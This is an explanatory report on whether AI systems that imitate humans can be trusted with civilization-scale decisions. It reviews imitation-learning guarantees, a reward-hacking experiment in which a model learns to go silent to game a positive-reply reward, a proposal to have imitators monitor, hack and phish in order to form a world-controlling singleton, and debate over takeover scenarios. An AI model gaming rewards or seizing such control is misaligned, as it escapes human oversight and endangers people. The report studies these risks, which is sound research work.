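# Is human-level risk acceptable when AI systems that imitate humans make civilization-scale decisions?

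## What is an AI imitator, and what is human-level risk?

Imitation learning trains an AI system on records of situations and the actions people took in them. Training adjusts the system until it gives those actions a high probability in those situations. An imitator is an AI system trained to choose the actions that a person would choose in the same situation, and the demonstrator is the person or group whose behaviour it copies. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) treats the imitator and the demonstrator as policies, which are rules for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.

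An AI that faithfully imitates a person should be about as dangerous as that person. Most people never come close to causing a catastrophe, which gives those who worry about AI catastrophes a reason to like imitators. But this is less reassuring when the imitator does AI research, controls weapons or governs a country, because most people never have the means to cause a catastrophe.

### A worked case: copying chess players

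Chess provides a simple example of the method. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) built Maia, a chess program designed to predict the move a person would play, whether or not it is a good one. They used games from Lichess, a free website on which people have played over a billion games. They sorted the games by the players' skill ratings into nine bins, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate neural network on 12 million games from each bin. For every position, the network received the board and the twelve preceding moves, and produced a probability for each possible next move. Training then adjusted the network's parameters to make the move the human had played slightly more probable.

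Let *s* be the situation, *a* the action the person took, and *p*(*a* | *s*) the probability the system gives to that action. Training minimizes the average of −log *p*(*a* | *s*) over all the records. With enough data, this average is smallest when the system's probabilities equal the human frequencies. Suppose a thousand players reached the same chess position, and 700 recaptured a piece, 290 retreated and 10 gave away their queen. A perfect imitator would give these moves probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%.

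Two imitators with identical training can carry different risks, depending on how they pick their moves. An imitator that draws moves at random according to the probabilities keeps that 1% and loses its queen as often as the players did. One that always plays the most likely move, as Maia does, never makes that blunder. But it never takes any other rare action either, and where the stakes are higher, the rare action may be one cautious person's refusal to go along.

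Maia's best versions matched the human move between 50.8% and 52.9% of the time. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, matched it about 41% of the time at most, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, 46%. Maia also predicted people's large errors better than Leela did. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could search made it lose more often but did not make it play like a weaker human. This matters for safety claims because a system can have the same overall failure rate as people and still fail in entirely different situations.

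The technique has improved since. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate current predictor of human moves, and Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, gives its match rate as 57.1%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that even the same amateur does not always choose the same move in the same position, so we should not expect a rate near 100%, and a rate in the fifties is compatible with quite good imitation. However, the match rate is an average over hundreds of thousands of mostly ordinary positions, so we can infer almost nothing from it about behaviour in the one situation in a million where a catastrophe is possible.

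### What "as safe as a human" leaves out

Human-level risk is the chance of catastrophe if people, rather than AI systems, made the same decisions. Civilization-scale decisions are those that could, if they go wrong, kill a large share of humanity or permanently damage its institutions. Examples include an order to launch nuclear weapons and a laboratory's choice to keep training an AI system that its engineers may be unable to control.

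Saying that an imitator is as safe as a human at civilization-scale decisions leaves out, first, which human is meant. All nine Maia chess networks could be said to play like a human, but each best predicted the moves of players at or near its own rating. "As safe as a human" covers at least as wide a range, from a conscientious officer to a reckless one. It is even less clear which human a language model imitates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model learns to continue text by every sort of person in its training data, and that its context then evokes a particular persona, which may not be benevolent.

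The demonstrator may also be a group, as it usually is in government, and imitating each member separately may not reproduce how the group behaves. Hanna tested this with eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen. He trained a model of each player only on games against outsiders, had the models play one another, and compared the results with 1,609 real games among the eight. One training method mainly made the pattern of wins, draws and losses more realistic, while another mainly made the choice of openings more realistic. Hanna suspects that the remaining differences are due more to current methods than to any fundamental limit. Still, the models only partly reproduced the group's play, even though chess has fixed rules and complete records, which a cabinet in a crisis lacks.

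The task and its conditions matter as much as the person being imitated. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the fastest games. They also dropped moves by players with under 30 seconds on the clock from their tests, because those players might be moving at random. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the figures describe people with at least a little time to think. Likewise, an imitator of rested officials at their desks is no evidence of how those officials would act at three in the morning with ten minutes to decide.

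Finally there is the period. Take some invented numbers: an official makes 50 civilization-scale decisions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Her risk is about 1 in 20,000 per year. Now put 1,000 copies in her place, each working ten times as fast. Together they make 500,000 decisions a year, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^500,000 ≈ 39% per year.

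Each decision is exactly as safe as hers. (The sum assumes that the copies err independently, which is doubtful for copies of one person.) Whether the number of decisions grows like this depends on the job. A faster officer does not receive more missile warnings, but faster researchers probably run more experiments. The risk per decision can therefore be human-level while the risk per year is hundreds or thousands of times what people have lived with so far.

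### Where the question comes from

The idea of having AI copy people for the sake of safety is older than today's chatbots. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, observed in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that imitation was already a dominant way of training AI, though few researchers thought of it in those terms. Translation systems copied human translators, and image recognition systems copied the people who labelled the images. Christiano considered what would follow from relying on imitation deliberately in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He described a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. The copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do." It will not plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place, and we can see why without a theory of machine motivation.

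Christiano nevertheless thought the approach seriously flawed, because a machine can rarely match a human exactly. In his example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a person who succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise lets the pile collapse. The robot can fail exactly as the person does, but it needs 10 seconds to succeed. By many natural measures, its best imitation is then to fail every time, since this matches the person's behaviour in 5% of trials, while stacking slowly never does. One such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Taken from the robot's behaviour to the person's, it is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20) if the robot always fails, and infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does that.

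A robot that drops blocks is harmless, but the same kind of failure is more serious when the task is a safety check. If a system can only perform the check more slowly than the people it copies, it may match their record best by imitating the times they skipped it. Christiano concluded that training a system to imitate a person does not guarantee that it will do only what the person would do, and that the outcome depends on how the system approximates behavior it cannot fully reproduce.

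Michael Cohen, also an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. He granted that an imitator with too little data or a poor approximation could fail as in the block example, but he expected it to learn whatever human abilities were within its reach. In his 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?* he asked whether enough imitators, running much faster than people, could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly artificial general intelligence. The data would come from a group of "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions" in a house with a computer. They would respond at the keyboard to images, videos and other material, and the system would learn the group's policy. Once the imitation was good enough, its developers would freeze it and run many copies.

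He had in mind "preventative policing" on a global scale, or creating a singleton, a single power with no rival. In the comments under the post, he listed some of the tasks: monitoring computers and individuals, writing code, hacking, phishing, making money and managing other imitators. So the proposal gave civilization-scale decisions to imitators from the start, and several commenters objected that people might not be safe in such unusual circumstances. Cohen later worked with Marcus Hutter on a formal version. Its main theorem bounds how probable an event can be under the imitator if it would have been unlikely under the demonstrator.

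### How far today's language models are imitators

A language model goes through two different kinds of training. The first, pretraining, is very large-scale imitation. The model receives a stretch of text, mostly written by people, and training raises the probability it gives to the token (a word or part of a word) that the author wrote next. Maia was trained the same way, on moves instead of text. Developers often follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning on selected examples of good answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classes this as the same kind of next-token prediction.

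The second sort is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not a human would behave that way. The model produces an answer, the answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) distinguishes between scores given by a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and scores given by checking an answer against a known solution. Preference scores involve people as judges of the behaviour, but nobody needs to have behaved that way.

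Developers add this stage because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, the same limit that made the imitator look safe. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) predicted that imitation would be unlikely to stay competitive because of this limit, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the same reason for going beyond supervised fine-tuning.

Researchers can measure how far the later training moves a model from its human source, at least in conversation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, each before and after this training, by having them continue real conversations in place of the human speaker. The results were scored with MAUVE, a measure on which 1 means that human and machine text are statistically indistinguishable. On three collections of online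 conversation, the pretrained versions scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the later versions scored substantially lower. In one conversation, the other party opened with a greeting and asked how the speaker was. The human and the pretrained model each answered in a few words, while the later version went straight on to say it wanted outdoor seating.

These models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters. Their later training also mixes further imitation with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward. The drift also varies by question. *SimBench* (2025) found that pretrained models predict people's answers best on questions where people disagree, while instruction-tuned models do best where people agree.

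Even the pretrained model imitates people only in a limited way, because text records what people say. Kang and colleagues stress that the training data contain no direct record of what the writers did, and that people often act differently from how they say they will. This gap is serious for civilization-scale decisions. For example, people have written a lot about how to respond to a missile warning, but very few have ever had to act on one.

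Today's assistants therefore began as imitators, and later training changed them. Safety arguments based on imitation apply best to the pretrained model and weaken as reinforcement learning accounts for more of the system's behavior. This report's question can still be asked about the purest case, a system that copies people well, and experts disagree about that case.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction, and they reject six arguments to the contrary. Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, argue that ordinary human flaws could become a serious danger in a system that can outpace people and run as many copies at once.

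## What does a formal guarantee promise if the person being copied can cause a catastrophe?

The theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda mentioned above is about imitators that get only one try. Earlier theory assumed that the situation restarts after each episode, undoing any damage. Civilization-scale decisions don't allow restarts, so this theorem is a natural place to look for a guarantee.

If the rest of the world reacts to a perfect imitator as it does to the demonstrator, the two obviously carry the same risk. But a real imitator has to learn from a limited number of examples, and Cohen and Hutter could prove only a much weaker guarantee for it.

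### How the imitator chooses

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Given any history of actions and observations, each model assigns a probability to every possible next action. Each model also has a starting weight, its prior probability of being the true one. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the updated weights form the posterior. The imitator's own actions don't change the weights, because they aren't evidence about the demonstrator.

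The imitator then ranks the models from heaviest to lightest. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The models it keeps are the top set. The designers choose α, which is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more models.

For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. Here is an invented case, in which an officer sees an alarm and can either wait or escalate:

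| Model of the officer | Weight | Wait | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 29.5% | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 100% | 0% |

With α = 0.01, model 3 drops out because its weight is below 1%. Among the remaining models, the lowest probabilities are 70% for waiting and 10% for escalating, and the imitator asks the officer the other 20% of the time. If model 1 is true, the officer alone would escalate in 10% of cases. The imitator also escalates by itself in 10% of cases, but the officer escalates in a tenth of the cases where it asks, for a total of 12%. So even this cautious rule can raise the risk, by a factor of at most 1 + θ per step.

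If model 3 is the true model, the real officer never escalates, but the imitator escalates 10% of the time without asking anyone. The safety results therefore hold only while the true model stays in the top set.

The idea of assuming the worst of several plausible models came from a reward-seeking agent that Cohen and Hutter described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). They hoped that agent would outperform some of its human teachers, which an imitator does not try to do.

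### What the theorems say

By Theorem 2, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is the true model's starting weight.

The other results depend on a quantity *s*:

*s* = |*A*| × α^−3 × (24/*w* + 12)

By Theorem 1, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most *s*, however long the imitator runs. Because this sum is finite, questions to the demonstrator must eventually become rare. Without this bound, the other results would be trivial, because an imitator that always asks is exactly as safe as the demonstrator but saves nobody any work.

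Theorem 5 is the safety result. Let *B* be any bad event within the first *t* steps, and *p* its probability if the demonstrator acts the whole time. The probability that *B* happens under the imitator, with the true model in the top set throughout, is at most

*t*²*s* / [ log(*t*²*s* / 27*p*) − 3 log log(1 + (*t*²*s*)^(1/3) / 3*p*^(1/3)) ]³

where the logarithms are natural. The designers do not have to say in advance what counts as bad, because the theorem covers every event at once. As *p* shrinks toward zero, so does the bound. But *p* enters only through its logarithm, so the bound shrinks extremely slowly.

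Theorem 5 also requires what Cohen and Hutter call fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether a person or the imitator chose an action. A foreign government may well behave differently once it learns that a machine is answering its signals, and then the theorem does not apply.

### A worked example

Take a case that favors the theorem. There are only 2 actions, the true model starts with half of all the weight (*w* = 0.5), α is 0.01, and the imitator acts for 100 steps. Then

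*s* = 2 × 1,000,000 × (48 + 12) = 1.2 × 10^8

and *t*²*s* is 1.2 × 10^12. A step in the proof gives an easy way to find where the bound drops below 1. This happens when *p* is smaller than e^−(*t*²*s*)^(1/3). The cube root of 1.2 × 10^12 is about 10,627, and e^−10,627 is about 10^−4,615.

So the theorem limits the imitator's risk only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is below roughly 10^−4,600. That is about as unlikely as shuffling a deck of cards into one particular order 68 times in a row. For the theorem to guarantee that the imitator's risk is under 1%, the demonstrator's would have to be below about 10^−21,400.

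The true model might also leave the top set, which adds at most α/*w* = 2% to the risk. The overall guarantee is therefore only that the risk is at most 2%, even for an event that the demonstrator would never cause. A smaller α reduces this figure but makes *s* much larger. Reducing it to one in a million requires α = 0.0000005, and Theorem 5 then gives a meaningful bound only if the demonstrator's risk is below about 10^−92,000,000.

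A cruder argument gives a tighter bound here. Since θ is at most 1, the imitator is at most twice as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action, provided the true model is in the top set. Over 100 steps, the probability of a bad event can rise by a factor of at most 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so an event with a probability of 10^−40 under the demonstrator stays below about one in 8 billion. With these numbers, Theorem 5 gives a tighter bound than repeated doubling only after roughly 360 million steps at the earliest. But doubling doesn't help much with realistic risks either. If the demonstrator has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe over the period, the bound exceeds 1 after 20 steps.

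An upper bound above 100% gives no information about the risk, so it doesn't show that the imitator is dangerous. This bound is loose partly because it covers every possible demonstrator and environment, including perverse ones in which the bad event happens just when the imitator is asking unusually often. Cohen and Hutter are also unsure whether the heavy dependence on α is necessary or comes from their method of proof.

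In the paper's toy example, the imitator asked far fewer questions than the proven limit. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent, with α = 10^−14. For one recommendation, the models in the top set gave probabilities between 11% and 44%, and the imitator used 11%. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent about 487 times per run, or 1.5% of the time, and no client ever quit. If all models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 limits the number of questions to around 10^50, so asking at every step would also have satisfied the theorem. However, the imitator's models included the true travel agent, whose behavior was very simple.

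### Where the safety of the demonstrator comes in

The theorem takes *p*, the demonstrator's own risk, as given. To get a safe imitator, we therefore have to assume that the demonstrator would almost never cause the catastrophe in question (the safe-demonstrator assumption).

Cohen and Hutter support it with an informal remark that, in a world largely governed by humans, "we keep most truly devastating events below even ..." They offer no data, which is reasonable in a mathematical paper, and they do not specify a period. A risk of 1% per year compounds to 63% over a century. Whether the remark is true depends on the human record with dangers such as nuclear weapons and pathogens. Even if it is true, 1% is far from the probabilities at which Theorem 5 becomes informative.

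I think the more useful lesson is that the mathematics treats "never" and "rarely" very differently.

If the true model is in the top set of models and the demonstrator gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the minimum over the set is also zero, so the imitator never takes that action. The guarantee therefore protects well against acts that the demonstrator would refuse under any circumstances. It gives almost no protection against the occasional mistakes of careful people, such as misreading a warning or skipping a check when tired. These mistakes account for much of the danger in human decisions when the stakes are this high.

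### When the real person is not on the list

All of these theorems assume realizability, meaning that one of the models on the imitator's list matches the true demonstrator exactly. Cohen and Hutter call this assumption a main weakness and accept that some mismatch will always remain in practice. They consider it plausible that the imitator avoids a bad event if the best approximation on its list does, but they did not prove it.

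One response is to expand the list to include every program that computes a policy reasonably fast, with a starting weight that halves for each additional bit of program length. But then the true model starts with almost no weight. If the shortest program that behaves like a certain official is a million bits long (an invented figure), *w* is around 2^−1,000,000. Since α has to be smaller than *w*, *s* grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/*w*, and the bound becomes useless.

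Watching the official before the imitator takes over can raise *w* quickly, because models that predict her badly lose weight. But it does little to separate the models we most need to tell apart, which make the same predictions for ordinary days and different ones only for a missile crisis.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines ordinary imitation learning when the true demonstrator is missing from the list of candidate models. It measures error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that the imitator and the demonstrator give to whole sequences of actions. This error need not grow with the length of the sequence when the demonstrator is on the list, but otherwise the squared distance can grow in proportion to the length, even though the list contains a much better model. Small errors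 lead the imitator into situations it has not seen, where it makes further errors, like a self-driving car slowly drifting off the road.

In principle, a different training method avoids this growth, but it is computationally impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, for one simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. These are worst-case results, so a particular imitator may do much better.

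Even when the candidate models include the true one, this sort of guarantee is poorly suited to catastrophes. It ensures only that the imitator's chance of catastrophe exceeds the demonstrator's by no more than the Hellinger distance between them. Suppose we want the added risk to be at most one in a million. With just 1,000 candidate models and 99% confidence, the formula that Rohatgi and colleagues cite for the favorable case requires about 23 trillion recorded sequences, and nobody will ever record that many nuclear crises.

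Another approach drops the list of weighted models and relies on similarity between situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent can ask a mentor what to do, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The paper's negative result is that if the mentor's policy could be anything, an agent that rarely asks will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly avoid it. Its positive result requires the agent to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn, so the agent still needs a correct list in another form.

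The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, minus the agent's own. The agent can bring this close to zero while asking the mentor less and less often. But zero regret only means that the agent is as likely as the mentor to avoid catastrophe. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each of 5 million steps, its chance of avoiding one throughout is only 0.7%, so even an agent that is certain to fail has a regret of just 0.7 percentage points.

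In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that must also do their job well. They again measured success against a mentor who may be far from ideal. Their bound also weakens quickly as situations take more numbers to describe. With 10 numbers, halving the bound on average regret takes about 4 million times as many steps.

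### When reinforcement learning starts from an imitator

Developers who apply reinforcement learning to a language model often penalize it for moving too far from the pretrained model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They hope that a model that stays close to an imitator of people will not do anything people would not do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail even if the people being imitated are perfectly safe.

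An open-minded imitator can rule out very little in new situations. Suppose one hypothesis is "this person behaves as she always has." A slightly longer program can express a second, "she behaves as she always has until a certain event happens for the first time, and then does whatever earns the most reward." If the event has never happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so a Bayesian imitator must give the second some weight. A reward-seeking agent can wait for the event and then act on the second hypothesis. The length of the extra code limits the resulting KL divergence, however safe the person is.

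More data helps little. It can only make simple first-time events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open-weight language model, played a teacher talking to a student and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The model had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for the whole conversation. It learned to use much of this budget early to switch to a pattern in which the teacher said nothing and the student tended to say nothing back. Continuing the silence then used very little of the budget. Another language model judged the original teacher better than the 10-nat version 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

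The teacher's silence is not catastrophic, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly confirm their theorem because today's systems are too weak. But it shows that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behavior that people would hardly ever show and that an imitator gives little probability. Sampling actions directly from the imitator would seldom produce such behavior.

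They propose keeping the agent close to the pessimistic imitator from the 2021 paper instead. As long as the true model is in the top set, that imitator, when choosing by itself, never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The proof also still assumes realizability and demonstrators who never attempt the thing we want to prevent.

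The last condition is stricter than it may appear. If an event has zero probability under the demonstrator, a finite KL budget keeps it at zero. But suppose the demonstrator causes it one time in a million, and the agent's actions decide whether it happens. A budget of 10 nats then lets the agent raise its probability to about 76%, even if we measure the budget from the real person rather than an approximation.

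### Guarantees that ask less of the demonstrator

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) get a much stronger bound by combining several models. Only some of the models need to be safe, and nobody has to know which. The algorithm draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and checks how likely each model is to produce it. It readily accepts the candidate if even the lowest of these probabilities are fairly high, and usually rejects it if only one or two models would have produced it. After *R* rejected candidates, it abstains. The designers decide beforehand how many models to count as the safest, and the combined system's risk is at most *R* times the average risk of those models. If that average is one in a million and *R* is 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000 per output.

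This number is useful, unlike those from Theorem 5, but only because the method starts with models that are already safe. If all the models produce the same unsafe output, the method offers no protection. Models that imitate ten officers with the same training and the same faulty radar could easily make the same mistake. The method also counts abstaining as safe, which may be wrong when a decision is due in minutes.

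*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) does not assume that the demonstrator is safe. Its system learns to drive from recordings of real highway traffic, and a separate safety layer replaces any action unless some fallback, such as emergency braking, would still avoid a crash under worst-case assumptions about the other drivers. This works even if the recorded drivers were unsafe. But the designers have to supply a formula for what counts as a collision, a model of how vehicles move and a set of fallback maneuvers. It is hard to see how anyone could write these down for an international crisis, where even doing nothing may lead to catastrophe.

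## Does the fact that no human has destroyed civilization show that copying humans is safe?

The formal guarantees assume the demonstrator is safe, so anyone who wants to rely on imitators has to argue for that separately. The simplest argument is that people have never wiped themselves out, so a good copy of people shouldn't either. Cohen and Hutter give a careful version of this argument in their paper on the existential safety of imitation learning, a 2024 preprint published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025.

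### What the argument covers

The preprint describes an advanced imitator that gains total control over humanity, "to the point of making everyone defenseless", and then causes human extinction or allows it to happen. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people would accept extinction if they had it. An imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor copy of any human, and easy to tell from one. Since an advanced imitator should copy people well, Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would very likely not end humanity in this way.

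They argue that this puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts extinction. Because training pushes the system toward being indistinguishable from people, that person should have to justify every step of the story. The rest of the paper rebuts six such stories. Most of them involve hidden goals inside the imitator, like the unaligned planning that Krueger feared in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), rather than the risks of an accurate copy.

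The paper's title and abstract are about extinction in general, but the short argument covers only extinction that follows a takeover. A nuclear war, an escaped pathogen or a reckless AI project could kill most of humanity without anyone attempting a takeover.

The argument is much weaker in these cases because it relies on the premise that people would not accept extinction. That premise is a reason to expect that nobody would choose extinction deliberately, but an official who misreads a radar screen makes no such choice. Suppose he would wrongly order a launch in one severe alarm out of 10,000 (an invented figure). An imitator that does so at the same rate is a perfect copy, and nobody could tell the two apart by their behavior. So although nobody has ever started a full-scale nuclear war, an imitator that started one would not necessarily be a poor copy.

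Reckless AI projects are an even harder case for the argument. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier work on plausible conditions under which running a sufficiently competent long-term planning agent would probably lead to human extinction. They say it will be necessary to restrict the spread of such agents, presumably because people would otherwise build them. An AI that accurately imitates a developer who would build such an agent would build it too. So if Cohen and Hutter are right about the danger, imitation makes AI research safe only if the people being imitated would refuse to build these agents.

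Like other safety arguments based on imitation, this one does not cover models trained with reinforcement learning, which in 2025 included all cutting-edge language models, according to Cohen and colleagues.

### Did people lack the ability or the desire?

Vasco Grilo shared Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 April 2024. Matthew Barnett replied the same day that he agreed with the conclusion but found the reasoning weak. He wrote that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has ever been able to, so we can infer little about who would want to. He added that we have "zero data" on what a person would do after suddenly acquiring that much power.

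A small calculation shows why this matters. Take two views of human nature, with invented numbers. On the restrained view, a person who is able to take over the world does so one time in 1,000. On the ambitious view, it is one time in 2. If ten people had been able to take over and all ten had declined, the restrained view would have given that outcome a probability of 99%, and the ambitious view about 0.1%. The record would then favor restraint by a factor of about 1,000. But if nobody was ever able to, both views predict a history without takeovers, and the record favors neither. Thousands of years of history add nothing unless they contain real opportunities. (Survivorship is a further problem, since nobody would be around to study a record that ended in extinction.)

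"Zero data" is perhaps a little too strong. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world, though it is doubtful that it could have. Some rulers have had nearly total power over a single country, and a few, such as the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, killed a large share of their people. These cases are mixed evidence, and they are too few and too different from control over all of humanity to show much.

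Barnett thought it would have been a stronger argument to say that imitators are safe because they would not be very powerful. Cohen and Hutter use this idea elsewhere in the paper. In one of the six stories they reject, an imitator continues a tale about a superintelligence and takes over the real world in the process. They answer that a human author can describe how a fictional machine conquers a fictional world, but cannot devise a plan that would work in ours, so a copy of the author could not do so either. They also describe human planning as "a bit lazy", which gives some reason to expect restraint even from capable people, who rarely pursue a goal by every means available.

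However, being unable to destroy civilization is a poor reason to trust a system with civilization-scale decisions. Barnett pointed out that almost any AI can be made safe by keeping it weak, and he thought it unsound to rely on this in the long run. Imitators are attractive largely because they can be fast and numerous. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen was fairly sure that 7 billion imitators, roughly one to monitor each person, would be enough to take over the world, and he thought he might become confident that 1,000 would do. His proposal aimed at a singleton. If it succeeded, somebody would have total control over humanity, and the only remaining protection would be how the imitators and their operators chose to use that control.

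### Grilo's defense

Grilo thought that people's desire was limited as well as their ability. He argued that wealth has diminishing returns, so somebody who receives $10 million has little reason to take risks to reach $10 trillion, which he put at a tenth of global resources. Investing the $10 million would make her and her family nearly as happy. A good imitator would share this attitude. He added that people usually gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would be behaving quite unlike a person. He also expected there to be many imitators, because inventions have historically spread through the economy, and thought that one imitator would be unlikely to gain control over all the others. Finally, he argued that extinction would remove one reason people like power, which is that others praise them.

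Barnett agreed that an imitator would probably share our diminishing returns and so avoid very large risks. But he thought many people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it. The share might be below half, but he would be surprised if it were below 10%. Grilo thought it was very few, and neither had data. If Barnett's 10% is right, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen people would take the money is

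1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

What counts is therefore how many people, or how many different imitators, get the chance, and whether the others can stop them.

Grilo's best reply is the one about diminishing returns, because it gives a reason to expect restraint that does not depend on the historical record. It explains why a typical person would not scheme to control a nuclear arsenal. But we learn little from it about how she would use an arsenal that came with her job, and a government that appointed imitators would be handing them power in this way. The reply about gradual gains has the same weakness, because an operator could start 10,000 copies in an afternoon even if none of them wanted more power. Barnett also objected that people gain power slowly because they cannot gain it quickly, which is again a fact about ability.

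Having many imitators makes it less likely that one of them will rule the rest. Barnett accepted this, but said the imitators would then be safe because their power is limited, not because of their motives. A balance of power also doesn't prevent wars, since powers that check each other have fought throughout history. And if the imitators are copies of one person, they may all make the same mistake.

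The two also disagreed about how long limited power would last. Grilo pointed out that people 500 years ago had little control over people today, but that this did not mean they faced a high existential risk. Barnett expected biological humans to become an ever smaller part of a world filled with AI systems, and thought they might one day be threatened, as hunter-gatherers have been by industrial societies. He said he was concerned about the long term and not so worried about the short and medium term.

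### People who want mass death

Geoffrey Miller objected that the argument was "extremely naive" because some people do want humanity, or a large part of it, to die. His examples included radical environmentalists, religious extremists and many kinds of racists. He also thought calls for extinction would follow naturally from antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children.

Cohen and Hutter allow for such people, since they claim only that very few humans would accept extinction. But the rarity of such people reduces the risk only if the AI imitates someone else. Grilo replied that extremists would not train the most powerful models. He put the cost of Gemini, Google's language model, at $630 million and expected leading models to become even more expensive. He argued that by the time a terrorist group could afford a model that capable, others would have much better ones, which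 would imitate ordinary people. He thought the danger depends on terrorists' share of the world's resources, which he expected to shrink.

This is a reasonable answer to worries about who trains the model, but less so to worries about who is in the data. Cohen explained in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* that an imitator trained on several groups would pick one of them and act like that group for a while. Suppose that one person in 100,000 in the training data would kill most of humanity if given the means (again an invented figure), and that the imitator picks a person at random for each of a million tasks. It would then act like such a person on about ten of the tasks. Developers could reduce this number by choosing their demonstrators more carefully, but then the safety would come from that choice, not from most people being harmless.

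Grilo also distinguished between calling for human extinction and being willing to cause it. He said that most people who argue for a smaller population would not kill anyone, even if they faced no consequences. That is probably true, but text seldom records what its writers do, so an imitator trained on it may not learn the difference.

On religious extremists, he noted that even 6 billion deaths would be terrible but far from extinction, since the world's population reached 2 billion only in 1927. That answers an objection about extinction, but anyone deciding whether to give imitators control of weapons also needs to know how likely they are to cause a catastrophe that kills 6 billion people.

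### Ordinary people in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in online debates about AI safety, has raised a problem that applies even to kind and sensible demonstrators. He described these "human safety problems" in two posts from around 2018, both listed on the Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page. A machine learning system that performs well on situations like those in its training data can fail badly when the situations change (distributional shift), and an opponent can search for inputs that make it fail (adversarial examples). Dai saw no reason to think that human values are free of these weaknesses.

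*Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the idea, quotes a description of the human as "a really badly designed AI", safe only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. Dai suggested that outside that range, people's values might give essentially random answers. This could happen if they gained great power too quickly for their moral development to keep up. AI systems could also offer them temptations they can't resist, like much stronger versions of addictive video games. Even a system that sincerely tried to help people work out what they want could come across moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

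Dai considered deliberate manipulation a separate problem in which the attacker has an advantage. Checking whether a target has accepted an idea is easy, so an AI can learn from its successes. Teaching an AI to protect people is much harder, because nobody knows exactly how to separate manipulation from useful information.

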